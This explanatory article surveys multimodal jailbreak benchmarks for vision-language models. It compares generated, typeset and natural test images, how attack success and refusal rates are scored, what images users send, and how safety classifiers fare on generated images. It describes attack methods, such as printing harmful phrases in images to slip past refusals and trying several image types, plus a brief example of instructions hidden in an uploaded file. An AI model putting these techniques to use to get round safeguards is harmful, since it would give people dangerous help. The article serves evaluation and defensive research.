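# Synthetic versus natural images in multimodal jailbreak test sets

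## What is a multimodal jailbreak test set, and why are its images usually generated?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as open models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which anyone can download and run. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) describe the typical design as three connected parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors, a connector converts those vectors into a format the language model can use, and the language model reads them together with the user's words and writes the answer. The language model has usually already had safety training, so it refuses many harmful requests that arrive as text. Gong and colleagues argue that this training may not cover requests that arrive through the image, because nobody has safety-trained the three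 parts as a whole.

A multimodal jailbreak is an input combining an image and text that gets a model to give harmful help it has learned to refuse. A multimodal jailbreak test set is a fixed collection of such inputs that researchers use to compare how often different models give harmful answers. Most of the images come from text-to-image models or from software that prints words on a plain background. People who use deployed models also send photographs, memes, screenshots and scanned documents. Test scores indicate how a deployed model will behave only to the extent that results on generated images carry over to these other kinds.

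*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on VLMs into optimization-based ones, which add computed noise to a picture, and generation-based ones, which make a new image whose visible content carries part of the harmful request. Whether a test image resembles a real one matters mainly for generation-based attacks, because they rely on what the image shows.

### From a request to a score

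A test item pairs an image with a request, typically a sentence asking for something that a provider's usage policy forbids. In some sets, the text contains the whole request and the image only adds context. In others, the builder moves the words that reveal the harm out of the text and into the image, either written out or as a picture of what they name. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides its 100,440 image-text pairs this way, with 51,000 that have the harm in the words and a harmless picture, and 49,440 that have the harm mainly in the image.

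The model under test then answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge is usually another AI model with a written set of rules. The attack success rate is the share of items that draw a harmful answer. Weng and colleagues define it in this way, with lighter notation here:

```
ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(F(image, text))
```

D is the set of items, F(image, text) is the model's answer, and I equals 1 if the judge counts the attack as successful and 0 if not. For example, *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) put 97 questions about illegal activity to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, with the key words printed in an image. The judge, GPT-4, marked 77 of the answers unsafe, an attack success rate of 79.4 percent.

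The refusal rate is the share of items that the model declines to answer. Liu and colleagues added it because a low attack success rate is ambiguous. A model that cannot read the image or follow the question will give an irrelevant answer, which the judge will correctly label safe. In their tests, the open model IDEFICS looked safe largely for this reason, while LLaVA-1.5 hardly ever refused. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, because some answers neither help nor refuse.

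That remainder can be most of the data. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, translated MM-SafetyBench into 12 languages and printed the harmful phrases in each language's own script. PALO, an open multilingual VLM, gave unsafe answers to up to 35 percent of the items in English script, but to only 0 to 4 percent in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. Its refusal rate for the non-English scripts was also close to zero, so it had missed the request rather than rejected it. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data at every stage of its training, did not show this drop. Its unsafe rates ran from 5 to 16 percent across language pairs, and its refusal rates from 4 to 21 percent.

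Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because papers define the same terms differently. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *USB*, compute the refusal rate over harmless requests, so a high value means an overcautious model, whereas Liu and colleagues compute it over harmful requests, so a high value is good. The choice of judge matters at least as much. Weng and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once with GPT-4 and once with a classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For FigStep, the method of Gong and colleagues for presenting requests as printed text, the average attack success rate over six models was 51.7 percent with GPT-4 as the judge and 25.1 percent with the classifier. That gap is larger than many of the differences between image types that researchers want to measure.

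### Where an image comes from and what it shows

Three kinds of image appear in these tests. A generated image is made by a text-to-image model, usually a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step until it fits a written description. A typeset image is made by software that prints words in a font, usually on a plain background. A natural image is one that existed before anyone built the test, such as a photograph, meme, screenshot or scan. Generated and typeset images both count as synthetic.

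These labels describe an image's origin, which is independent of its relevance to the request. For example, a photograph of a busy street paired with a question about explosives is natural and irrelevant, while an image of the object in the question made by a diffusion model is generated and relevant. If a test compares these two images and finds a difference, nobody can tell whether origin or relevance caused it.

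The experiment that led to MM-SafetyBench used only natural images, so it tested the effect of an image's relevance separately from whether the image was generated. Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 each of 300 harmful questions twice, once with a relevant picture from Google Images and once with a random picture from LLaVA-150K, a public training dataset. With the random picture, the attack success rate was about 5.1 percent for illegal activity and 2.3 percent for hate speech. It was much higher with the relevant picture. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a relevant picture activates the model's vision-language connection, which had no safety training, whereas the safety-trained language model dominates when the picture is irrelevant. They did not test this mechanism.

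They then built the benchmark itself from synthetic images. The Google pictures do not appear in its main results, so the paper has no numbers comparing web photographs with Stable Diffusion pictures on the same question.

Later surveys often blur the distinction between natural and synthetic images. Shi and colleagues use a single "visual" category for natural and diffusion images in their comparison of earlier safety sets. Qu, Li and colleagues (2025) sort 13 sets by image source in *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios*, but they list MM-SafetyBench as a mix of real and synthetic images, although its builders describe only synthetic ones.

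### How MM-SafetyBench was put together

Many later test sets copy MM-SafetyBench's method or reuse its items. Liu and colleagues started with the text. They took 13 scenarios from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, including illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, political lobbying and financial advice, and had GPT-4 write questions for each. They then removed near-duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely. This left 1,680 questions, ranging from 44 on malware to 167 on financial advice.

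GPT-4 then picked out the key phrase in each question, the few words that make it harmful or sensitive. From that phrase the builders made three images:

- a generated image, for which Stable Diffusion XL received the prompt "A photo of [key phrase]" and returned a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels;
- a typeset image, with the phrase in black on white, 1024 pixels wide;
- a combination, with the generated picture on top and the typeset phrase below.

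Each of the 1,680 questions is paired with three images, making 5,040 question-image pairs. In the last step, GPT-4 reworded the questions, replacing the key phrase in each with a reference to the image.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The eight-scenario columns are unweighted averages of the published rates for the eight scenarios where the judge looked for harmful content itself.

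| Input | 7B model, all 13 scenarios | 7B model, 8 harmful-content scenarios | 13B model, all 13 scenarios | 13B model, 8 harmful-content scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no image | 41.0 | 11.4 | 44.6 | 15.6 |
| Generated image | 45.4 | 16.1 | 45.2 | 16.1 |
| Typeset image | 71.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 56.1 |
| Generated and typeset combined | 72.1 | 55.6 | 72.9 | 57.0 |

On the 7B model, typeset images raised attack success by 30.5 points and diffusion pictures raised it by 4.4. On the 13B model, diffusion pictures raised it by 0.6 points. In some scenarios diffusion pictures lowered the rate, as for malware on the 13B model, where it fell from 32.1 to 11.4 percent. Adding a diffusion picture to the typeset phrase barely changed the average rate. The gap between the two image types was smaller on MiniGPT-4, another open model, where diffusion pictures added 5.7 points and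 typeset images added 10.7.

The headline averages also depend on scoring rules that have little to do with jailbreaks. In the legal, financial and health scenarios, an answer counts as safe only if the model says it lacks professional certification and adds a warning. In the two political scenarios, the model has to abstain. LLaVA-1.5 rarely did either, so its attack success rate in these five scenarios was already between 79 and 97 percent without an image, and adding one could not raise it much. On the other eight scenarios, the typeset effect for the 7B model is 44 points, clearly larger than the figure papers usually cite.

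None of these rows is a fully matched comparison, in which the request stays fixed and only one property of the image changes. The questions with images are worded differently from those without, so part of the 30 points could come from the rewording. The text-only baseline for LLaVA also seems to come from a different set or number of questions, because an attack success rate of 26.32 percent on the 44 malware questions would be 11.6 answers.

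Comparing the image types with each other is safer, but they differ in how much information they convey. A typeset image contains the exact missing phrase, while a diffusion picture has to depict its meaning and often fails. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dressed in Authority*, regenerated the MM-SafetyBench pictures with a stronger diffusion model and had GPT-4.1 check whether each one expressed the intended harmful meaning. It judged 70.2 percent of them ambiguous. For example, advanced models interpreted a picture meant to show someone hacking into a database as people archiving documents. The exact share deserves some caution, because it rests on a single AI judge and the paper promotes a rival dataset. If it is roughly right, though, the small effect of diffusion pictures in 2023 may be due as much to lost information as to safety training, and would then be a poor guide to the effect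 of a clear photograph of the same thing.

### FigStep and its printed requests

FigStep, which Gong and colleagues published in the same year, uses images of printed text and no pictures. GPT-4 wrote 50 questions on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid, and the researchers checked by hand that all 500 violated such policies. Each image contains the harmful request itself, not just the key phrase as in MM-SafetyBench, and the typed message that accompanies it is neutral.

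Gong and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 82.5 percent across six open VLMs. Weng and colleagues measured 51.7 percent with 200 other requests and a partly different group of models. Gong and colleagues attribute their result to how the parts of a VLM fit together, which lets the model link printed words to the right meaning without applying the refusals it learned for typed words. They named their 500 questions SafeBench. Ying and colleagues later gave the same name to a different set of about 2,300 items with pictures from a text-to-image model, so a score "on SafeBench" may refer to either.

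### The same images three years later

Both sets date from 2023, and the models first tested on them are long out of date, but the images are still used. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (August 2026) uses the 1,680 MM-SafetyBench questions to test GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0, with images generated by Z-Image, a newer model. Its judge rates answers from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 or 5 as a success, which is another definition of the metric. Malik and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench in June. For the half of Lingua-SafetyBench that puts the harm in the image, Shi and colleagues took 43 percent of the items from MM-SafetyBench and made another 41 percent from scratch. Their new images come from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from black text typeset on white, with the same maximum width of 1024 pixels.

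Other test sets use the same method with a different image generator. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extracts a key word from each question and gives it to the diffusion model PixArt in the same "A photo of" prompt, at the same resolution. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues) used a VLM to invent image descriptions and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate the images, which produced the 3,654 items of VLJailbreakBench in 2025. Zheng and colleagues merged 13 earlier sets into their benchmark USB and filled the gaps with images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, so more than 60 percent of its items are newly synthesized. The earlier sets include HADES, which is wholly synthetic; VLGuard and VLSBench, which mix sources; VLSafe and MSSBench, which use real images; and JailBreakV-28K, which tests whether jailbreaks written for text-only models transfer to VLMs.

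Natural images are becoming more common in these test sets. MemeSafetyBench and VLSU use them, and two more such sets appeared in the autumn of 2026. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) keeps questions from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep but replaces their images with pictures from the web, some redrawn by an image model as pencil sketches or pixel art. NatureMMJail, the dataset in *Dressed in Authority*, starts with pictures from Google Images. *MMJailBench* (2026), which appeared in August, instead aims to separate the factors that make a multimodal jailbreak work.

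Where the table below gives two sizes for a test set, the first comes from Qu and colleagues and the second from Zheng and colleagues. The counts for some sets differ widely, probably because the two groups counted different releases or subsets.

| Test set | Year | Size | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 2023 | 5,040 pairs | Generated, typeset, and both combined |
| FigStep (SafeBench) | 2023 | 500 questions | Typeset |
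| HADES | 2024 | 750 / 11,000 | Synthetic |
| VLGuard | 2024 | 1,000 / 3,000 | Natural and synthetic |
| VLSBench | 2024 | 2,200 / 2,300 | Natural and synthetic |
| VLSafe | 2024 | 5,800 / 4,100 | Natural |
| MSSBench | 2024 | 1,800 / 700 | Natural |
| VLJailbreakBench | 2025 | 3,654 items | Generated |
| Lingua-SafetyBench | 2026 | 100,440 pairs in 10 languages | Mostly generated and typeset |
| USB | 2026 | 13,175 items, plus 3,785 in a harder set | Over 60 percent newly synthesized |
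| SceneSafetyBench (*Scenes as an Attack Surface*) | 2026 | 400 pairs | Web images, some restyled |
| NatureMMJail | 2026 | 2,500 pairs | Natural |

### Why builders generate their images

Test images are usually generated largely because the requests are written first. For MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, OmniSafeBench-MM and the new part of USB, the builders started from a list of forbidden topics, wrote requests for them, and only then needed images. Qu and colleagues call this approach risk-oriented. It produces hundreds or thousands of sentences that each need a picture, and a generator can supply one for any sentence within seconds. Qu and colleagues instead started from photographs in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and asked an AI model what could go wrong in each. They argue that the risk-oriented approach ties a test to risks its builders thought of beforehand, and that heavy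 reliance on synthetic images makes it insensitive to real situations.

The reason builders give most readily for generating images is that it saves effort. Liu and colleagues say that making large image-text datasets is "challenging and time-consuming" and present their automatic procedure as the solution. Wang and colleagues say that a shortage of varied multimodal data had forced earlier work to rely on images crafted from lists of harmful text. The sizes of the natural sets partly support these claims. Of the sets that Qu and colleagues list as having only real images, the two whose builders chose pictures by hand have about 100 and 1,800 items. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* has 400 pairs after manual review. NatureMMJail has 2,500 pairs, but an AI model wrote ten requests for each picture, so the set uses only about 250 photographs if all the requests were kept.

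However, large datasets can be built without generating images. Qu and colleagues automatically assembled 35,610 image-text pairs, using pictures from large public collections and AI models as filters. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a pool of more than 200 million real photographs from search engines, news outlets, social media and other sources, filtered for relevance to safety. Real pictures that fit a particular harmful request are still scarce. Qu and colleagues include only harmless pictures with harmless text, which they concede rules out topics such as drugs and gambling. Even with its large pool of real photographs, *SafeAtlas-VL* added synthetic images.

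Zheng and colleagues make the fullest case for synthesis, based on coverage. They distinguish 61 categories of risk and four pairings of harmful or harmless images with harmful or harmless text, which gives 244 combinations. When they pooled the existing sets, only 146 combinations, or 59.8 percent, had at least 20 items. They argue that scraped images tend to be easy cases, because platforms have already removed the worst material, and that filling every combination with them is "practically impossible". They say they select items for their power to draw out harmful answers and give little weight to naturalness. An item stays in the benchmark only if at least one of 12 open models answers it harmfully. That rule is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means that USB's scores cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary inputs cause trouble. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that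 the set may not capture the complexity of real queries.

Synthetic images also give the experimenter control. Liu and colleagues could turn one key phrase into three images, which let them compare image types question by question. Shi and colleagues translated the printed phrases into ten languages and rendered them in suitable fonts, and Malik and colleagues did much the same in twelve. If either group had used photographs of real signs or documents, they would have had to find a matching photograph in every language.

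Licensing and privacy may also influence the choice. Photographs are usually copyrighted, and publishing a benchmark means redistributing every image in it. Screenshots and scanned documents often contain the names, addresses and account numbers of people who never agreed to appear in a test. Generated images mostly avoid these problems, and images of typeset text avoid them entirely.

The law limits which of the most harmful images a builder may collect. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and many laws also cover generated images, so synthesis doesn't avoid the legal problem. Liu and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both left the subject out of their test sets. For violent or otherwise dangerous scenes that are legal to show, generation saves researchers from searching for real examples, but it doesn't reliably produce usable images. Zheng and colleagues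 found risky images very hard to synthesize and wrote deliberately risky prompts to improve their chances of getting one. These kinds of material therefore tend to be scarce among both scraped photographs and generated images.

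## What images do users and attackers actually send?

Whether generated and typeset images distort a test result depends on what images a model receives in actual use. Several public collections record what people ask VLMs to do with images, but none sorts the images by origin, so researchers have to infer the shares of photographs, screenshots, scanned documents and memes in ordinary traffic from the tasks. There is far less public evidence on what images attackers send.

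### VisionArena

The largest of these collections is *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which contains 230,000 conversations about images from February to September 2024. They took place on Chatbot Arena, a free website where people try AI models and vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. About 73,000 people, writing in 138 languages, produced the 200,000 conversations in the chat portion. The other 30,000 are "battles", in which the user saw two answers side by side.

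Chou and colleagues grouped 50,000 randomly chosen English conversations by topic. People asked the model to help with maths and code, identify paintings and places, analyse tables and diagrams, and explain funny pictures or write stories about them. Most questions required the model to read text in the image, which surprised the researchers. This category is broad and covers questions about worksheets, street signs and captioned jokes, as long as the answer depends on the words. If anything, the automatic labels understate how common these questions are. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the classifier missed about 23 percent of the text-reading questions that a stronger model found.

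The categories describe tasks, so they are a poor guide to image types. "Homework" covers any image of an exercise or exam question, whether it is a phone photo of a worksheet or a screenshot of a PDF. "Humor" includes memes, but also requests for a joke about an ordinary photograph, so it can't be used to count memes. LMArena's own guide to the categories, *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, also sorts conversations by what the user wants.

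Even within this one site, the mix depends on how people use it. Direct chats contain more coding, homework and diagrams, while battles contain more captioning, humor and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that people use direct chat to get free help with daily tasks from commercial models. If so, direct chat would be closer to ordinary use. However, about 15 percent of conversations in the chat portion use a picture from the site's "random image" button, which draws on five existing datasets of cartoons, charts, documents, photographs with text in them, and paintings. Someone estimating what people upload would have to remove these first.

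The collection's 500-question benchmark is even less suitable as a sample of traffic. Chou and colleagues kept only single-turn English conversations and drew equally from each topic cluster, which makes sense for ranking models on varied questions but gives rare topics as much weight as common ones.

### Who is missing from a comparison site

Chou and colleagues think that most of their users live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in science or engineering. They list medical images, geospatial images and visual assistance as underrepresented. Chat histories donated by ChatGPT users suggest that the shortage of medical images matters. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and Europe, and health was the most common topic, at 10.1 percent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella,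 2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and wellness made up 10.1 percent of the Indian conversations and 17.3 percent of the Brazilian ones. These figures are for all conversations, most of which probably contain no image, but people who ask about symptoms and prescriptions presumably also send pictures of rashes, pill packets and test results.

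People who depend on a model to see for them are another missing group. *BcQLM* (2025) describes the VizWiz dataset as having about 31,000 phone photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. Many are of poor quality or leave out part of what the question is about. A test set made of sharp, centred 1024-pixel pictures has no images like these.

Privacy rules and moderation also limit the data on some of the images that matter most for safety testing. Before release, Chou and colleagues deleted content with human faces or identifying details. This excludes most selfies, family photographs and identity documents, and probably many screenshots of private messages. The site also screened images for sexual content and child abuse, and it ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent content.

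Visitors to such a site also behave differently from people using an assistant at home. They know the site will publish their conversations, and Karnam and colleagues warn that this may change what people write in public collections. Many come to test models with puzzles and trick questions.

A few heavy users can also shift the results. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier comparison site, which gathered more than 20,000 conversations. The most common image subject there was entertainment, mostly games, films and television. In that site's chat data, Chou and colleagues found many duplicate prompts and oddly narrow topics, such as diseases of rice leaves and one cartoon dog. Only about a third of its images were unique, compared with 62 percent in VisionArena's chat portion.

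### Logs from Copilot and ChatGPT

Records from ordinary assistants avoid some of these problems. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42,617 sessions from August and September 2024 in which someone uploaded an image to Microsoft Copilot. The sample excludes business and school accounts. To protect privacy, the researchers never looked at the images. GPT-4o-mini wrote short summaries of each conversation and assigned up to two of ten "capabilities" that the task required.

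The most common task was recognizing what an image shows, such as finding defects in a building or counting products on a display, which occurred in roughly 30 percent of sessions. Extracting text occurred in somewhere between 9 and 17 percent. The range is wide because one table lists 7,136 such sessions and another lists 3,804, although the paper describes both as covering main and secondary labels.

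This doesn't necessarily conflict with VisionArena, where most questions involved reading. Chou and colleagues counted every question that required any reading, whereas a photographed algebra problem on Copilot could get "reasoning" and "knowledge" as its two labels, leaving none for reading. Code snippets, web page code and spreadsheet tables also appear in the Copilot summaries often enough that Ye and colleagues conclude that people send screenshots to avoid retyping formatted text.

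An audit of 200 sessions supports that reading. Two people judged whether each task could reasonably have been done from text alone, and on average they found that only 30 percent needed the image. In the rest, the image was mostly a convenient way to send something the user could have typed or described. Many test items also move words from the message into a picture, but test builders do this to get past a refusal, while Copilot users do it to save effort.

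Ye and colleagues checked their categories against ChatGPT conversations from November 2024 and January 2025. Only 23,413 of about 732,000 sessions, or 3.2 percent, contained an image, and that count includes pictures that ChatGPT generated, so it doesn't measure how often people upload them. OpenAI's usage study has a similar limitation. It puts "multimedia" at 7 percent of messages, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, but the newsletter forklightning attributes the category's growth to the arrival of image generation.

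Survey evidence is also indirect. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Up to a third reported behaviour that may enable attacks, but this behaviour was not limited to image uploads. The survey and the Copilot logs are more than two years old, and Ye and colleagues note that their sample comes from soon after Copilot became able to read images. Donated histories could provide newer data. Karnam and colleagues, whose collection runs to January 2026, invited participants to include their image files, but they studied topics, relationships and disclosure, not the images.

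### The mix depends on the subject

Direct counts of image types exist for questions on specialist subjects. *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), a benchmark for finding documents that answer questions that include images, classified the images in 29 subject areas. The table shows some of the counts.

| Subject area | Most common image type | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Ubuntu (help with a Linux operating system) | Screenshots | 95.1% |
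| Apple products | Screenshots | 86.2% |
| Economics | Charts | 83.0% |
| Aviation | Photographs | 75.2% |
| Travel | Photographs | 72.0% |
| Biology | Photographs | 68.1% |
| Quantum computing | Diagrams | 61.1% |

People may choose images differently on a forum than in a chatbot, so these shares are not estimates for ChatGPT or Copilot. But they vary so widely that a single "natural" mix is probably the wrong target. A test that fits a technical support company, which should expect mostly screenshots, could be a poor match for a travel app, which should expect mostly photographs.

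Real questions also differ from test questions in their wording. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) collected visual questions from Korean online communities and found that people leave out much of what a model needs to know. When the questions were rewritten to include the missing information, models' scores rose by up to 22 points. The researchers kept only 653 of about 86,000 candidate questions, so the set is weak evidence of how common any kind of image is. But it suggests that a test pairing a real photograph with a polished, complete request still doesn't reproduce what users send.

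### Screenshots that no person chooses

All of these collections consist of images that people uploaded or posted. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. It typically takes a screenshot after each action to see the result, so one task can involve dozens of images that no person selected. For a model that works mainly as an agent, screenshots may well outnumber all other images, and a sample of chat uploads would represent its inputs poorly.

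Agents also make it harder to separate ordinary users from attackers, because the user may have an innocent goal while a stranger controls part of what appears on the screen. The same can happen in a chat. Grosse and Ebert give the example of an employee who uploads a PDF or image from outside the company to a chatbot with access to office software. The file may well be harmless, but a susceptible chatbot could act on any instructions hidden in it. This attack differs from a multimodal jailbreak, in which the person sending the image wants the harmful answer. It also restricts the attacker more, because the image has to pass for a normal document or web page.

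### Attackers

No public sample appears to be representative of the images people submit when they try to jailbreak a deployed model. The test sets in the previous section aren't, because researchers supplied the images rather than attackers. Companies that run VLMs could presumably build a representative sample from their logs, but publishing it would expose private and sometimes illegal material and reveal which attacks work.

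Other kinds of record can show that an attack happened without showing how common it is. A laboratory's misuse report covers cases the laboratory detected and decided to publish. The attacks in a red-teaming competition, where people try to break a model for prizes, reflect the competition's rules and rewards. An incident database depends on someone noticing harm and reporting it. All three could provide useful example images, but none could show the proportions of photographs, screenshots and generated pictures among real attempts.

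Grosse and Ebert found that about a quarter of the regular users they surveyed had attempted a jailbreak, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. They defined jailbreaking loosely, counting anyone who had tried to get an answer after the chatbot refused. They asked about motives but not about whether the attempts involved images. They also argue that ordinary users and many real attackers rely more on simple tricks than on the heavy optimization common in academic attacks. If so, attacks with computed noise are probably rare in practice, and images that anyone can make or find in a minute are more likely.

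The comparison sites may contain some real jailbreak attempts. Lu and colleagues report that models on their site had safety failures when users deliberately provoked them, although the benchmark built from that site filters out unsafe images. Chou and colleagues did not screen the text of direct chats with open models, and they note that those messages are therefore available for study. As a start, someone could search them for harmful requests and classify the accompanying images. This would miss any images the filters caught, and visitors to a research site may not resemble people with a serious harmful purpose.

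Without such data, we don't know how often attackers use images when text might work, which types of image they prefer, or whether they switch types after a refusal. A test builder therefore can't claim that a set has the same mix of image types as real attacks.

### Why users and attackers need different summaries

Ordinary users choose images for reasons unrelated to the model's defences. Someone asking about an error message sends a screenshot whether or not the model handles screenshots safely. For these users, it makes sense to average results across image types, weighted by how often each type appears in the product's own traffic. This average estimates how often people will get a harmful answer or a needless refusal. Severe failures on an image type that hardly anyone sends should barely change it.

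Attackers choose images for their effect on the model, so a failure on one kind of image could matter a great deal. On MM-SafetyBench, for example, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers far more often when the image was a typeset phrase than when it was a diffusion-generated picture. An attacker who knew this would use typeset phrases every time, so averaging the two rates would understate the danger.

Even the rate for the best single image type can understate how often an attacker succeeds, because an attacker can try several types on the same request. Suppose a test has two requests, and the model answers the first only when it comes with a photograph and the second only when it comes with a typeset image. Each image type has an attack success rate of 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both gets both answers. The relevant figure is the share of requests for which at least one available image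 works. Calculating it requires testing every request with every image type, and few published tables report results that way.

How close real attackers come to that figure depends on their persistence. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity may try one image and give up, while a determined attacker can automate the search. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for the image types tested than to a forecast. It also doesn't cover image types that the builders left out, which is a serious gap if the set is entirely synthetic and a photograph or screenshot would have worked better.

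Synthetic images are a realistic choice for an attacker. Typing a phrase into an image editor takes seconds, and open image generators run on a home computer without a company's content filter. An attacker may send a typeset request even though it looks nothing like ordinary traffic, so a test that removed such images to look more natural would miss part of the real threat.

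## How do generated pictures differ from photographs for a model?

A generated picture and a photograph of the same thing can differ in their pixels, style, layout, image encoder embeddings, and how clearly they show the intended content. Most measurements of these differences come from tasks other than jailbreaking, such as classifying images as safe or unsafe or naming the objects in a scene.

### UnsafeBench and its two sets of images

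Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made the main direct comparison on unsafe content in *UnsafeBench*. With a language model's help, they turned the 11 categories of forbidden content in OpenAI's policy for its image generator DALL·E into 158 search phrases, which they used to search two collections. LAION-5B, a public index of images from web pages, returned 5,815 images, which they count as real. Lexica, a gallery where people publish generated pictures, returned 7,117, most of them from Stable Diffusion.

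Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or not classifiable. Two of them judged each image, and the third settled disagreements. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They dropped the 13 percent of real images and 29 percent of generated ones that they could not classify, for example because an image was blurry or contained unreadable text. This left 10,146 images. It probably also made the generated set look better than raw generator output, since badly generated images were the most likely to be dropped.

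The generated images had a lower signal-to-noise ratio than the real ones and higher entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. Qu, Shen and colleagues conclude that generated images tend to be noisier and more complex. However, some of this difference may come from file formats. Real images in research datasets are mostly JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, while generated ones are mostly PNGs, which keep it.

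Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, show how much the format can matter. They saved the same 80 photographs at seven sizes and 19 compression settings, and measured how strongly an image encoder associated each copy with the phrase "an AI-generated image". The typical shift was 0.91 times the standard deviation among real photographs. They also gave real and generated images different formats, swapped the formats, and ran ten trained detectors of generated images on both versions. The swap changed the scores of eight detectors by 5.7 to 35.7 points. Comparing PNG pictures from a generator with JPEG pictures from the web therefore changes the format as well as the origin.

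### Which classifiers do worse on generated images?

Qu, Shen and colleagues tested eight classifiers on UnsafeBench. Five were conventional image classifiers, and three were VLMs that they asked whether each image was safe. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines how many unsafe images it catches with how many of its alarms are correct:

```
F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
```

TP is the number of unsafe images the classifier flagged, FP the number of safe images it flagged, and FN the number of unsafe images it missed. The table shows scores for sexual images (the category most of the classifiers cover) and overall scores for the three VLMs.

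| Classifier | Training images | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | All 11 categories, real | All 11 categories, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter (built into Stable Diffusion) | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | – | – |
| GPT-4V | Undisclosed | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.712 | 0.707 |
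| InstructBLIP | General image-text data | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.520 | 0.589 |
| LLaVA | General image-text data | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.426 | 0.634 |

The direction of the gap depends on the classifier. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on 800 generated images and did better on them. Training data is the obvious explanation for these three results, and Qu, Shen and colleagues consider it a key factor. It less easily explains the result for LLaVA, which had no special training on generated unsafe images but showed the largest gain on generated images of any classifier in the table.

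The gap between real and generated images varies widely by category, which the overall averages don't show. GPT-4V's averages are almost identical, but its score for illegal activity fell from 0.897 on real images to 0.701 on generated ones.

Some of the category gaps are artefacts of the F1 score, which tends to rise with the share of images that are unsafe, even if the classifier is no better. In the hate category, 22 percent of the real images were unsafe, compared with 10 percent of the generated ones. GPT-4V scored 0.556 on the real images and 0.254 on the generated ones. Across both sets together, it wrongly flagged 42.5 percent of the safe images in this category and missed 14.4 percent of the hateful ones. If it had made errors at these rates on each set, it would have scored about 0.50 and 0.30, so roughly two thirds of the gap comes from the different shares of unsafe images.

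The sexual category is a better comparison because the shares of unsafe images are closer, at 69 percent of the real images and 61 percent of the generated ones. This difference should slightly lower every score on generated images, so it can't explain why LLaVA and MultiHeaded did better on them.

Qu, Shen and colleagues also added small amounts of computed noise to images that the classifiers had classified correctly. Six of the seven classifiers they could test this way made more mistakes on generated images than on real ones. The gap was largest for MultiHeaded, whose average accuracy under noise fell from 50.7 percent on real images to 40.8 percent on generated ones, even though it was trained only on generated images. Image origin may therefore also matter somewhat for optimization-based attacks.

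More recent evaluations of image-safety classifiers tend to use only generated images or only photographs. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected generated images that participants had identified as harmful and ran them through ShieldGemma 2, a newer moderation model, which rated 55.5 percent of them as safe. ShieldGemma 2 covers only violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so some of the images it missed may show harms it wasn't designed to detect. Because the test included no photographs, it can't show whether generated images are harder for the model to classify.

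### Style and layout

Qu, Shen and colleagues grouped misclassified images by similarity to find out why some classifiers did worse on generated images. Many of the misclassified generated images were in an artistic style, such as a painted nude or a fantasy battle. Others were grids of smaller pictures, usually four or nine.

They then tested these features on real images. They chose 20 sexual and 20 violent images that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had classified correctly. Q16 is another conventional classifier trained only on real images. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each image as an oil painting at six strengths, and also rearranged each one into 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids. After they removed images whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the painting style became stronger and the grids became finer.

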